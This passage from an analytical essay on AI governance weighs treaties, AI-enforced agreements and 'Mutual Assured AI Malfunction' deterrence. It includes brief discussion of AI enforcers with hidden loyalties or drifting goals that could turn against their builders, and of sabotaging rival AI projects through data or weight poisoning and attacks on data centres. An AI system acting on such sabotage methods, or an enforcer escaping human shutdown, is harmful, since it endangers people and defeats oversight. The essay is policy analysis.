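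Over a long period, even a loose requirement may fail. If each of two governments has a 2% chance each year of ceasing to want the treaty, the chance that both still want it is about 92% after two years and 67% after ten. With five governments, the chance that all still want it after ten years is about 36%. Companies face the same problem when owners replace their managers. A company may also rewrite its promises while the same people are in charge, as earlier changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety commitments suggest.

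The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how hard it can be to separate changed goals from changed circumstances. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might attack first. The United States left the treaty in 2002, arguing that it now faced threats from other states and terrorists. By then, the Soviet Union no longer existed and a different US president was in office, and either change might have been enough to end the agreement.

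Some parties, such as Carlsmith's power-maximisers, might not want a treaty in the first place.

### Letting AI enforce the treaty

Two countries could try to protect a treaty from later leaders by having AI systems enforce it. Forethought describes how each country could align its military and police systems with the treaty, much as a dominant power could align such systems with a constitution. If a president later wanted to break the treaty, the country's own robots would refuse to help, which would make cheating very difficult and the temptation to cheat less important.

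Each country would have to verify several things about the other:

- The enforcing systems really have the goal of upholding the treaty, and understand its terms in the same way as both governments.
- No secret army, police force or data centre remains outside their control.
- Nobody has given the systems a hidden loyalty to one side.
- Updates and successors will keep the same goal.

Counting robots would help with only part of this. The countries would also need to understand the systems' internal workings well enough to tell a sincere enforcer from one waiting for an opportunity. Today's methods cannot reliably make that distinction, though MacAskill thinks advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, could make it possible in principle.

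Using AI to enforce a treaty would make it depend less on governments continuing to want it, but the AI's goals would then have to stay stable. If each country's enforcers had a 99% chance of keeping the right goal through each update, and failures were independent, the chance that both countries' enforcers would keep it through 50 updates would be only about 37%. A shared design would make their failures less independent, but a single flaw could then turn both countries' enforcers against the people who built them.

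A treaty with an expiry date would be safer. Both countries could renew it every five years after rechecking the AI systems that enforce it, provided that people kept the power to switch those systems off. But if either government could switch off its own systems at any time, it could also escape the treaty. The two governments might need to switch them off jointly, which would again require cooperation.

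AI inspectors are less dangerous because they only report violations. If one reports falsely, governments can send another inspector or look for themselves before they act.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that cannot agree on a treaty may still be able to deter each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI, or seemed likely to lose control of it, would expect its rivals to disable the project.

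Rival states could begin by spying, then secretly damage training data or a model's weights. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile attacks and wider threats would be a last resort. Moving a data centre underground would offer some protection, but construction could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. The paper argues that these weaknesses already make deterrence the norm between AI powers.

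Whether a threat works depends on both its strength and the goals of the government it is aimed at. Let q be the chance that sabotage stops a project, V the value of winning, and C the loss from being attacked. A government gains by racing if

(1 − q)V > qC.

Suppose the chance of sabotage (q) is 90%, the value of winning (V) is 100 and the loss from being sabotaged (C) is 20. Racing then offers an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 18, so the government should hold back. A leader who valued winning twice as much would race, because the expected gain would rise to 20 while the expected loss stayed at 18. But the original leader would also race if better security lowered the chance of sabotage to 80%, since the expected gain would be 20 and the expected loss 16. Deterrence can therefore fail because goals change, or because technology changes while goals stay the same.

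Defensive acceleration could make deterrence less stable, because the secure software that protects hospitals also protects AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only way left to threaten them would be with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. It also questions whether deterrence could stop AI progress permanently. Smaller or more widely spread projects would be harder to find, and a mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could start a war.

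Deterrence requires leaders to keep valuing survival above victory. They must fear an attack enough to stop their own project, yet be willing to risk a conflict to stop somebody else's. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI in the hands of "rational actors" for this reason, but a rational leader can still prefer a high risk of extinction to living under a rival. Competition may also bring such leaders to power if voters or generals regard caution as weakness.

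### Applying the test

A joint slowdown depends on the goals of managers, investors and governments for as long as it lasts, perhaps a year or two. It reduces competition among its members, but companies outside the agreement can keep racing. A treaty can cover more companies, but it may need to last for decades and so survive many changes of government. It removes only the competition its terms cover, and rivals may compete harder in whatever it leaves out, as in the chip example.

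Under deterrence, states continue to compete, and the threat of sabotage has to restrain them constantly. One reckless leader could end the arrangement. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would gradually make deterrence more like a treaty.

Pauses, treaties and deterrence don't require the parties' values to converge. Two governments can disagree about religion, democracy and the distant future, provided both prefer mutual restraint to an open race. Deterrence also requires some agreement about which losses would be unbearable. While ordinary restraint lasts, it also depends much less on AI systems' goals, because people can limit development without trusting the systems. Once development resumes, developers still have to want to align the next generation of AI, and they have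 to succeed.
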